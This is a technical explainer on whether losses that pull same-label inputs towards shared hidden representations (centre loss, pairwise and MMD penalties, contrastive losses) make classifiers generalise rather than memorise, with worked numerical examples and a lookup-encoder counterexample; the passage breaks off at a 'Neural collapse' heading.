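# Can training same-label inputs to share internal representations make a neural network generalise instead of memorise?

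## What do memorising and generalising mean, and what does an ordinary loss leave open?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An engineer collects examples with known labels (the training set) and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels.

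The engineer already has the labels of the training examples, though, so a network that is right only about those is of little use. Generalisation is correct prediction on inputs that the network did not see in training. Memorisation, loosely, is getting a training label right by storing that example, without relying on any pattern it shares with others. Both give the right answers on the training set. One proposal for making generalisation more likely is to reward a network for forming similar internal representations of inputs with the same label, as well as for giving them the same answer. To judge this proposal, we first need to know what ordinary training rewards.

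### Encoder, classifier and cross-entropy

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer inside the network produces for one input is that input's hidden representation. We can split the network in two just before its last layer, as *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) does. Everything before the split is the encoder, which turns an input x into a hidden representation g(x). The last layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies g(x) by a table of weights W to produce one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

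*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard terms for describing how well this works. The empirical error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The true risk is the chance that it misclassifies a new example from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so researchers estimate it by measuring the error on a test set of labelled examples held back from training. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes that is widely used in this literature, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

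The training algorithm needs a single number to push down, and that number is the loss. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy. For N training examples it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p, with p = exp(score of the correct class) / Σ exp(score of each class)

The outer sum runs over the training examples, and p is the probability that the network gives to an example's correct class. If an example's scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so p is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises p to 0.87 and lowers the loss to 0.14. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the network classifies every training example correctly. Papyan and colleagues call this later part of training the terminal phase, and much of what matters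 for the proposal happens then.

Cross-entropy is an output-only loss. Each term in its formula involves a single example, whose hidden representation enters only through the scores that the last layer computes from it. Examples do affect one another in training, because they share the same weights, but the objective does not reward any particular relation between their representations. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Class-wise Invariant Representation Learning* (Belharbi, Hérault and colleagues, 2017) objects that the output layer has a target, while the hidden layers get only the error that flows back from the output.

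### A rule and a lookup table with the same loss

Addition on a clock with 97 hours illustrates the gap. The input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 96, and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 50 and 60 give 13. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trains on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs, about 2,820, and keeps the rest for testing.

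Two networks can have the same training loss but generalise very differently. One might add the numbers and take the remainder, while the other stores a table of the 2,820 training pairs with their answers and produces an arbitrary answer for anything else. If each gives a score of 10 to the correct class of every training pair and 0 to the other 96, both have a training loss of 0.0043. On the remaining 6,590 or so pairs, the adding network is always right, and the table is right about once in 97 tries.

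*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulation built from two hard-coded tables. Both score perfectly in training, but on the test inputs one gives the right answers and the other gives confident wrong answers.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that for any training set, any number of classifiers fit it perfectly and disagree elsewhere. In practice, the training algorithm determines which one results. This is well understood for linear models, where the standard algorithm (stochastic gradient descent), starting from zero, finds the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit. But small weights are a poor guide to accuracy. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, fitted such a model to images of handwritten digits. When they preprocessed the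 images and fitted it again, the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that newer explanations, based on a built-in preference for "simple" solutions, still lack a theorem linking this kind of simplicity to generalisation. A same-label constraint can be read as a deliberate way to select among the classifiers that fit.

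### The random-label test

Zhang and colleagues showed that real networks, like the lookup table, can store tens of thousands of arbitrary answers. They trained standard image networks after replacing every training label with a random one, without changing the learning rate or other settings. No pattern connects the images to random labels, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising. The results below are from networks trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

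| Network and data | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. The networks therefore did not generalise at all, though they fitted the training set almost as well as before. Random labels took longer to fit, but only by a small constant factor. Even with two safeguards, weight decay (steadily pulling the weights towards zero) and dropout (blanking random parts of a layer during training), the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels on ImageNet. However,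 AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each made of d numbers. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, with 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, that is about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in their small Inception network.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labelling of CIFAR-10. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on both training and unseen images. So networks that fit the same random labels do not learn a common rule.

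Attri and Guth also found that networks needed fewer passes through the data as the training set grew. Their fitted curve for random labels gives nearly 60 passes to reach 95% training accuracy with 3,125 images, and about 36 with all 50,000. They do not know why the number falls. If a network stored each example separately, the number would not depend on how many other examples there were, so the description "lookup table" is somewhat oversimplified.

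### Two definitions of memorisation

There is no agreed definition of "memorise". Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Memorization in deep learning* and found contradictory definitions, as well as many papers that use the word as a synonym for "fit" or "learn". The discussion below relies mainly on two definitions.

The random-label test gives one definition of memorising, which is fitting labels that have no relation to the inputs. It describes what a network and its training procedure can do. This definition is unambiguous because a network can fit such labels only by memorising them, but it does not identify which examples a network has memorised when the labels are real.

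For that there is a score from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Train many networks on the full training set and record how often they get example i right. Then remove example i, train many more, and record how often those get it right. The score is the difference:

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i after training with i) − Pr(correct on i after training without i)

If 95% of networks classify a photograph correctly when it is in their training set, and 90% do when it is not, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.05. The other training photographs are evidently enough to predict its label. If only 10% classify it correctly without training on it, the score is 0.85, and most of the networks get it right only because they trained on it. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

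The two definitions are connected because the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap. For the small Inception network in the table above, the gap implies an average score of roughly 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. The score measures how much the network depends on one example, which is not quite the same as whether it has stored that example. If the training set holds two near-identical copies of a picture, removing one changes little, so both score close to zero even if the network has stored them.

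Computing the score as written would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared, for every example, the networks that had seen it with those that had not. They also tried a faster method, training the encoder once on all the data and retraining only the last layer on each subset, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the encoder. This is encouraging for a proposal that acts on the encoder's output, but the representations being compared may already encode the memorised labels.

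### Why memorising and generalising are not opposites

One network can both memorise and generalise, although machine learning courses often teach the two as opposites, as Feldman and Zhang remark. They are opposites at the extremes, where a network that has only memorised random labels does no better than chance on new data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every label, right or wrong, and still beat chance on the test set, though by less as the share of random labels rose. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) accordingly treats learning and memorising as separate properties, so a network may show both, either or neither. In its tests on pictures of pullovers and coats, memorising did not stop the networks from learning.

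Memorising can improve test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The high-scoring examples were a mixture of mislabelled pictures and unusual but correctly labelled ones. Feldman's explanation is that a learner must memorise rare examples to do well on others like them. So a training method that eliminated memorisation would not necessarily be an improvement, and we should judge same-label constraints by whether they favour the general rule where one exists.

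### Grokking

Sometimes a network moves from memorising to generalising on its own, long after it has fitted the training data. This is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), using small tables of arithmetic like the one above. In their best-known run, the network learned division on the 97-hour clock, with half the table for training. It was nearly perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Varma and colleagues argue that the switch happens because the general solution takes longer to learn but produces the same scores with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. This can't fully explain grokking, since the million-step run used no weight decay. Grokking is useful for studying memorisation because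 the same network first memorises and then generalises on the same data, with near-perfect training accuracy in both states, so researchers can watch what changes inside it.

### Variance within and between classes

Variance is the usual measure of how alike hidden representations are. The class mean is the average of the representations of all training examples in a class. The within-class variance is the average squared distance of the representations from their class mean. The between-class variance is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean, which is the mean of all the representations. When the classes are the same size, the two variances add up to the total variance. For example, if each representation is a single number, and two cats get 1 and 3 while two trucks get 7 and 9, the class means are 2 and 8 and the overall mean is 5. The within-class variance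 is then 1, the between-class variance is 9, and the total is 10.

A small within-class variance means little by itself, because it depends on the scale of the representations. Dividing every representation by ten cuts the variance to a hundredth without making cats any easier to tell from trucks. One therefore has to compare it with the between-class variance or fix the overall scale first. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, rescale the representations. They also distinguish within-class variance on the training set, which can be calculated, from within-class variance over the whole population of possible inputs, which is what bears on new data. The two need not match. A low training loss shows that a flat boundary can separate the classes in the training set, but it doesn't guarantee that one can do so for inputs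 the network has not seen.

Cross-entropy leaves much of the within-class variance unconstrained. If the encoder produces 512 numbers and there are ten classes, the ten class scores can depend on at most ten independent directions. Along the other 502 or more, the representations of two cats can differ by any amount without changing the loss. However, Papyan and colleagues found that in image networks trained well past zero training error, within-class variance on the training data shrinks towards zero without any explicit constraint, as part of a pattern they named neural collapse. Adding a constraint may therefore encourage something that long training already tends to produce.

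### The proposal and its two readings

The proposal is to keep cross-entropy and add a second term to the objective:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · (penalty for differences among same-label inputs)

The number λ sets the penalty's weight in the loss. In the adding example, where 50 + 60 and 6 + 7 both give 13, we might expect a network that has learned the rule to bring the two sums to a common internal state before answering. A network that looks up each answer separately, as in a table, need not do this, and the penalty would raise its loss. Belharbi and colleagues wanted samples of the same class to have the same representation, and they hoped this would help most when there are few training examples.

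A penalty can be a fixed formula set before training, such as the squared distance between two representations. Alternatively, another trained component can compute it, so that what counts as a difference is also learned. Fixed formulas have been studied much more, and it is easier to see what they require of a network.

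## How can training push same-label inputs towards the same representation?

A fixed same-label constraint is a formula that computes a number from the hidden representations of some training inputs, which the training algorithm then tries to reduce. Researchers developed these formulas for different problems, including face recognition and learning from very few examples. Some formulas reach their minimum only when each class's representations have shrunk to a single point, while others allow several separate clusters per class.

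All of these constraints have to fit the way networks train. At each step, the algorithm draws a mini-batch, a random sample of perhaps 50 to a few hundred training examples, and computes the loss on it. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the other way. A constraint can therefore usually compare only inputs in the same mini-batch.

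To compare the formulas on a small example, suppose the encoder produces two numbers per input. A mini-batch holds two inputs of class A, with representations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), and two of class B, with representations (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.6).

### Distances between pairs

The pairwise penalty of Belharbi and colleagues is the most direct version. It is the average distance between two inputs of the same class, averaged again over the S classes:

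penalty = (1/S) · Σ over classes (average distance between g(x) and g(x′), over all pairs x, x′ in the class)

They tried three measures of distance, which give these values on the four points (angles are in radians):

| Distance between representations a and b | Class A | Class B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean: sum of (a − b)² over the coordinates | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Normalised Manhattan: average absolute difference per coordinate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
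| Angle: arccos of a·b divided by the product of the two lengths | 0.245 | 0.322 | 0.283 |

An encoder that mapped every input, whatever its class, to the same point would reduce all three penalties to zero. For the angle penalty, mapping every input to the same direction would be enough. This total collapse differs from neural collapse, where each class has its own point. Cross-entropy prevents total collapse, because a classifier that receives the same representation for every input has to give every input the same probabilities. With ten equally common classes, cross-entropy then cannot fall below ln 10, or about 2.30.

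However, cross-entropy does not determine the scale of the representations. If the encoder shrinks every representation and the last layer's weights grow to match, the squared-distance penalty falls while the class scores stay the same. Weight decay discourages this by penalising large last-layer weights. Shrinking the representations does not change the angle between them, because the angle does not depend on length.

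For each mini-batch, Belharbi and colleagues' algorithm first takes a step that lowers cross-entropy, then another that lowers the penalty over all the same-class pairs in that mini-batch. Each term has its own optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. They use separate steps instead of adding the two terms because the gradients can point in conflicting directions, and adding them can cause problems. Alternating does not remove the conflict, since one step can still undo part of the other. The algorithm reshuffles the training set at the start of each pass through the data, so that over time most pairs appear together in some mini-batch.

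The penalty can act on any hidden layer, or on several at once. In the authors' illustration it acts on the last hidden layer.

### Distances to a class centre

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, had a practical reason to want tight classes. A face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training set, so it compares representations directly instead of predicting a class. Two photographs of a stranger should therefore land close together. They store a centre c for each class and penalise the distance to it in the last hidden layer:

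centre loss = ½ · Σ ‖g(x) − c‖², where c is the centre of x's class

If the centres are the exact class means, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8), the four squared distances in the example are 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05. The centre loss is half their sum, 0.07.

If each centre is the exact mean of its class, the centre loss and the pairwise penalty both reduce within-class variance, though the centre loss gives more weight to classes with more examples. In a class of n inputs, the average squared distance between two of them is 2n/(n − 1) times the within-class variance. Class A has a variance of 0.02 and n = 2, which gives 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, as before.

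The practical difference lies in how the centres move. To keep them exact, the algorithm would have to run the whole training set through the encoder after every step. Instead, it nudges each centre towards the inputs it has just processed:

c ← c − α · Σ (c − g(x)) / (1 + n)

Here the sum runs over the n inputs of that class in the mini-batch. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when a class is absent, and the centre of that class then does not move. α, between 0 and 1, limits how far a few mislabelled examples can move a centre. With α = 0.5 and a centre for class A at (0, 0), the two points would move it to (0.3, 0.033), a third of the way to their mean. Early in training, the loss can therefore draw inputs towards a point that is not yet the mean of their class.

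Wen and colleagues report that with the centre loss alone, the representations and the centres shrink to zero. They therefore also train with cross-entropy, adding the two gradients in a single step. In their main face experiments, they give the centre loss a weight λ of only 0.003.

### Matching two mini-batches

A network can adjust too closely to whichever mini-batch it has just processed. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Compact Features via In-Training Representation Alignment*, try to reduce this by drawing a second mini-batch at each step. It plays no part in the cross-entropy. The encoder processes it, and a penalty then compares the two mini-batches class by class in the last hidden layer. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution:

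MMD² = (average K within batch 1) + (average K within batch 2) − 2 · (average K between the batches)

K(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

K measures similarity, from 1 for identical points towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how fast K falls, and in practice the paper uses the median distance between samples. The penalty is the average MMD over the classes. Suppose one mini-batch contains the first point of each class in the example, the other contains the second, and σ = 1. For class A, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.923 = 0.154, so MMD is 0.39. For class B, MMD is 0.60, so the penalty is 0.50.

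This is an odd use of the statistic, because both mini-batches are random draws from the same training set. Within a class, the two samples come from the same distribution whatever the encoder does. With very large mini-batches the penalty would therefore be close to zero even for widely spread classes. If each mini-batch contains n inputs of a class, the expected value of MMD² is

(2/n) · (1 − average K between two random members of the class)

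A tighter class does lower this, but the effect comes from sampling noise and weakens as n grows. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so a mini-batch of 100 has about one image per class. The method then behaves much like a pairwise penalty with an unusual distance.

Under a squared-distance penalty, the pull between two points grows with the distance between them, so outliers are pulled hardest. Here, the pull is instead proportional to that distance times K. With σ = 1, this is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.037 at 2 and 0.0004 at 3. Li and colleagues point out that outliers therefore have almost no influence, and that a class made of two well-separated clusters can keep both. They see this as an advantage over the centre loss, which assumes a single cluster per class.

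As with the previous two penalties, this one would be zero if every input had the same representation, and only cross-entropy prevents that. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10 and found that the normalised distance between same-class samples levelled off under cross-entropy alone but kept falling when they added their penalty. Long training can cause neural collapse without any penalty, so the distance may have levelled off partly because training was not long enough.

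### Losses that also push classes apart

The penalties so far involve only inputs with the same label. Another family of losses compares the distances between representations of same-label inputs with their distances to representations of other classes, so the loss itself discourages total collapse.

The soft nearest neighbour loss, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced in 2007, imagines picking a random neighbour for each input in the mini-batch, with near inputs more likely than far ones. The loss for input i is the negative logarithm of the chance that the neighbour has the same label:

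loss for i = −log [ Σ over same-label j of exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖²/T) / Σ over all k ≠ i of exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖²/T) ]

Here h is the representation, and the temperature T controls how much distant points count. For the point (1, 0) in the example, the squared distances to the other three are 0.08, 1 and 2. With T = 1 the exponentials are 0.923, 0.368 and 0.135. The same-label neighbour's share of their sum is 0.647, so the loss is 0.44.

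Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, learn the temperature during training. They apply the loss to every hidden layer with a negative weight, which mixes the classes inside the network, whereas a positive weight would separate them. They report slightly better test accuracy from this mixing, the opposite of what the proposal would suggest.

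The supervised contrastive loss of Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, has a similar structure, but it usually replaces cross-entropy while the encoder trains. The procedure is:

1. Make two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image in the mini-batch.
2. Run all the views through the encoder, which gives 2,048 numbers per view, and rescale each representation to length 1.
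3. Pass these through a small projection network, which turns them into 128 numbers, and rescale again. Call the result z.
4. Compute the loss on the z vectors and update both networks.
5. When this is finished, discard the projection network, freeze the encoder, and train a linear classifier on the encoder's output with cross-entropy.

For a view i (the anchor), let P be the set of other views with the same label (the positives). Its term in the loss is

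loss for i = −(1/|P|) · Σ over p in P of log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ over all a ≠ i of exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ]

where |P| is the number of positives and τ is again a temperature, which Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1.

To work out one term of the loss, suppose the four points are outputs of the projection network. Rescaled to length 1, they become (1, 0), (0.970, 0.243), (0, 1) and (0.316, 0.949). The anchor (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.970 with the other member of class A, and 0 and 0.316 with the members of class B. Dividing these by τ = 0.1 and taking exponentials gives about 16,340, 1 and 23.6. The positive, the other member of class A, has a 0.9985 share of the total, so the loss is 0.0015. With τ = 1, the share would be 0.527 and the loss 0.64.

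At the low temperature, this term is close to its minimum even though the two class A points are still 14 degrees apart. Class B is so much further away that closing the gap would barely reduce it. The centre loss, by contrast, would keep pulling the two points together until the distance was zero.

Here is what each objective gives on the four points, and what it would give if they all coincided:

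| Objective | On the four points | If all four coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise penalty, squared distance | 0.14 | 0 |
| Centre loss, exact centres | 0.07 | 0 |
| MMD between two mini-batches, σ = 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Soft nearest neighbour term for (1, 0), T = 1 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Supervised contrastive term for (1, 0), τ = 0.1 | 0.0015 | 1.10 |

The value 1.10 is ln 3, because each of the three neighbours has a share of one third when all the points coincide. These two losses therefore penalise total collapse by themselves, so Khosla and colleagues can train the encoder without cross-entropy.

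The soft nearest neighbour loss sums over same-label inputs inside the logarithm, while the supervised contrastive loss sums over them outside it. Suppose an anchor has two same-label inputs in the mini-batch, one nearby with a share of 0.8 and one far away with a share of 0.001. The soft nearest neighbour loss is −ln 0.801, or 0.22, so one close neighbour is nearly enough to make it low. Frosst and colleagues note that a class can therefore stay split into several clusters and still have a low loss. The supervised contrastive loss is the average of −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.001, or 3.57, mostly because of the distant input. This loss is lowest when all of an anchor's same-label inputs are equally similar to the anchor. Khosla and colleagues also tried putting the sum inside the logarithm and got much lower accuracy on ImageNet (67.4% against 78.7%), which they attribute to less stable gradients.

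The projection network loosens the constraint on the encoder because the loss is computed from z. A linear projection from 2,048 numbers to 128 discards at least 1,920 directions, so the encoder's representations of two cat images can differ along those directions without affecting the loss. Howe also uses a projection, from 128 numbers to 64, in the clock addition experiments, but adds the supervised contrastive loss to the ordinary task loss instead of training in two stages.

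### An entropy penalty that loses the label

Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, start from information theory. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain a quantity Y is, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left once we know C. If Y is the representation of a random input and C its class, then

H(Y) = I(Y, C) + H(Y | C)

I(Y, C) is the information that the representation carries about the class. The rest of the representation's entropy, H(Y | C), is variation within classes, which the method is designed to penalise. In principle, a network can reduce this variation to zero without losing any information about the class.

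They cannot compute it directly, though. It would need a separate entropy estimate for every class, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet a mini-batch has hardly any examples of each. Standard estimators would also need a histogram for every unit (a single number in a layer's output). So they make a series of substitutions:

1. They add up the entropies of the individual units, which can only overestimate the entropy of the layer.
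2. For each unit, they replace the class C with a hidden on/off variable Z, which indicates whether the pattern that the unit detects is present in the input.
3. They replace entropy with variance, using the fact that entropy is at most ½ ln(2πe · variance).

The penalty that results is a sum over all layers, units and inputs in the mini-batch:

Σ [ p(on) · (y − μ_on)² + p(off) · (y − μ_off)² ]

Here y is the unit's value before the activation function, p(on) is 1 − exp(−y) for positive y and 0 otherwise, and p(off) is 1 − p(on). The algorithm updates running estimates of the two averages μ after each mini-batch. A unit whose values cluster around its "on" and "off" averages has a lower penalty than one whose values spread out.

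The class label no longer appears in this formula. The second substitution is valid only if the class determines whether the unit is on, which it often doesn't. If a unit detects wheels and only some photographs of trucks show a wheel, the unit will be on for some trucks and off for others, and the penalty does nothing to bring the two groups together. To support the substitution, Blot and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in trained networks with two-valued ones and retrained the layers above. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, from 83.25% to between 82.0% and 82.7% for AlexNet. This is good evidence that on/off states carry most of the information needed to predict the class, but it doesn't show that inputs of one class share those states.

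Total collapse is again possible in principle, since the penalty would be zero if every unit were at a negative "off" average, but cross-entropy prevents this. *SHADE* is a same-label constraint in its aim, but the formula that Blot and colleagues train with is closer to a general penalty on variation within units.

### Cost per mini-batch

Belharbi and colleagues restrict the penalty to pairs within a mini-batch because the full training set has too many same-class pairs. For example, 50,000 images in ten equal classes form about 125 million such pairs, while a mini-batch of 100 images, ten per class, has only 450. Computing the distances for those 450 pairs takes very little time compared with running the encoder.

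With many classes the problem is the opposite, because a random mini-batch contains too few same-label pairs. A mini-batch of 256 images has 32,640 pairs. If the classes are equally common, about 3,260 of these pairs share a label with ten classes, and about 33 with 1,000. Wen and colleagues trained on photographs of 17,189 people, where a batch would contain about two such pairs on average. The centre loss avoids this problem because the centres persist between steps, so each image has something to move towards. In their experiments, training took about 14 hours with or without the centre loss, but 22 hours with a contrastive loss on pairs of images, because that needed 42,000 steps to converge instead of 28,000.

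The supervised contrastive loss needs large mini-batches for the same reason. Khosla and colleagues used up to 6,144 images, each with two views, so the encoder processes 12,288 inputs per step and the loss compares about 75 million pairs. On ImageNet, this gives each anchor about 13 positives, whereas 256 images would give it about 1.5, including the other view of the same image. They found that 2,048 images are enough for most purposes. They also tried storing the z vectors of 8,192 earlier inputs for comparison, in what is called a memory bank. Mini-batches of 256 on eight graphics processors then gave slightly higher accuracy than the large ones, with much less computing power. The stored vectors are slightly out of date, as the centres are in the centre loss.

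The soft nearest neighbour loss also compares all pairs in a mini-batch, and Frosst and colleagues apply it to every hidden layer. For the MMD penalty, Li and colleagues report that training took 7.5% longer for a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100 and 3.9% longer for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which is surprisingly little for a method that runs a second mini-batch through the encoder. *SHADE* adds even less overhead, since it compares no pairs and stores only two running averages per unit. Howe's clock problem is small enough for every step to use the entire training set, about 29 examples for each of the 97 answers, so each step includes every same-label pair.

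### Matching computation instead of activations

All these objectives compare activations, the numbers that a layer produces. But a network can compute the same activations in different ways. For example, it could look up 50 + 60 and 6 + 7 as separate entries in a table, then produce the same activations for 13 in both cases. Training could instead reward the network for processing same-label inputs in a similar way, such as by using the same units or relying on the same features of the input. There is very little work on this. Methods that match gradients, attributions or active units exist, but nearly all compare something other than two training inputs with the same label.

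Gradient matching is the most developed approach. The gradient of the loss for one example describes how training on that example would change the weights, so two examples with similar gradients would change them in similar ways. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) describes a method that computes the average gradient G for each domain (a source of data, such as photographs or sketches) and maximises the inner product G₁·G₂ for pairs of domains. *Fishr* (2021) instead matches the variance of the gradients across domains. Both methods aim for accuracy on domains the network has not seen, and they group examples by domain, not by label.

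Classes could easily replace domains in these formulas, but the penalty takes extra computation to minimise. It is already made of gradients, so lowering it requires gradients of gradients. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, identify these second-order derivatives as a main obstacle, along with unstable training, and propose a method that doesn't add the gradient-matching penalty to the loss.

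The other difficulty with matching gradients arises in classifiers trained with cross-entropy. The gradient for the last layer's weights is the example's prediction error multiplied by its hidden representation, so matching gradients in that layer largely amounts to matching activations again. Once the network fits the training set, the errors are close to zero, so the gradients are nearly equal whether or not the network has memorised. A useful penalty would have to compare only the gradients' directions.

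*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) comes closest in wording, since it penalises fluctuations around a "class average" in the class-conditional gradients, which are the gradients of the class scores with respect to the input. But judging by the formula for the predicted probabilities, the average appears to be over the different classes for one input, not over different inputs of one class.

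An attribution maps how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, contributed to the prediction. *ATCON* (2022) trains a network so that two ways of computing this map agree on the same image. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) aims for nearly identical maps for an image and a copy with changes too small to see. The thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) penalises input gradients to encode expert knowledge of the problem. None of these compares photographs of two different cats. Such a comparison is difficult because if one cat is on the left of the image and the other on the right, their pixel maps should differ even when the network relies on the ears in both.

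Patterns of active units avoid that obstacle because they don't refer to positions in the image. *NNrepair* (2021) runs many inputs through a trained network and uses decision trees to find on/off patterns associated with a particular predicted class. It then uses these patterns as targets for correcting an intermediate layer. This is the closest method to a same-label constraint on computation, but it repairs an already trained network, and a pattern may cover only some of a layer's units.

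Some large networks use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each piece of the input. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines an expert path as the sequence of choices across the layers. With 8 experts in each of 12 layers, there are about 69 billion possible paths, so two same-label inputs that took the same path would share something quite specific. But the extra loss that engineers usually add to these networks is meant to spread the work evenly over the experts. It is calculated from how often the router picks each expert and doesn't use the labels.

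## Can a network satisfy the constraint and still memorise?

A large enough network can satisfy the constraint and still memorise, which is the main logical objection to the proposal. Training computes the penalty only on training inputs, so an encoder can bring it to zero by storing the class of each training input and mapping that input to a fixed point for its class. The last layer can then read off every training label, even if the labels follow no pattern, so cross-entropy is also close to zero.

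### A lookup encoder

The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network can fit any labelling supplies nearly everything we need. Their network computes

h(x) = Σ w_j · max(a·x − b_j, 0)

Here a is a list of weights that turns the input x into a single number, a·x. The sum runs over the hidden units, one per training example, and unit j has a threshold b_j and an output weight w_j. The construction has three steps:

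1. Choose a so that a·x is different for every training input. Almost any random choice works.
2. Sort the training inputs by a·x and put one threshold just below each, above the previous input.
3. The first input now activates only the first unit, the second input only the first two, and so on. Choose w₁ to give the first input its target output, then w₂ to give the second input its target, and continue to the end.

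In the original proof the targets are the labels. For a lookup encoder, we make them class points instead. Take two classes, with the point +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and four inputs with arbitrary labels:

| Label | a·x | Threshold b | Weight w | Representation h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | −8 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 12 | −1 |
| A | 4 | 3.5 | −8 | +1 |

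For example, h for the third input is 2 × 2.5 − 8 × 1.5 + 12 × 0.5, or −1. Inputs with the same label have the same representation, so the pairwise penalty, the centre loss and the MMD penalty are all zero. If the last layer gives class A a score of 5h and class B a score of −5h, the correct class scores 10 higher than the other on every training input, and cross-entropy is 0.000045. Fitting a different labelling would change only the weights w.

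The network can map a new input anywhere, depending on the arbitrary choice of a and the thresholds. An input with a·x = 2.5, between the two B inputs, gets −4, and one with a·x = 1.5 gets +2. Attri and Guth found a similar arbitrariness in trained networks that memorise random labels. Across different starting weights, such a network is equally likely to predict each label for a given test image, so its test accuracy is at chance.

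For ten classes, the encoder can use the same a and thresholds, with a separate set of weights w for each of its ten outputs. On CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues prepared it, the encoder needs about 552,000 parameters in total, a third as many as their small Inception network.

In the four-input example, we could detect the lookup encoder by checking whether new inputs also cluster tightly, but other memorising networks can pass this check. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, take any trained classifier and add layers that turn its decision into a list with a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Every input then lands on one of K points, where K is the number of classes. If the original classifier had memorised random labels, the new one still forms perfectly tight clusters on all inputs but predicts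 at chance on new ones. To assess accuracy, we would have to check whether new inputs land near the point for their own class, which requires labelled data from outside the training set.

### Neural collapse

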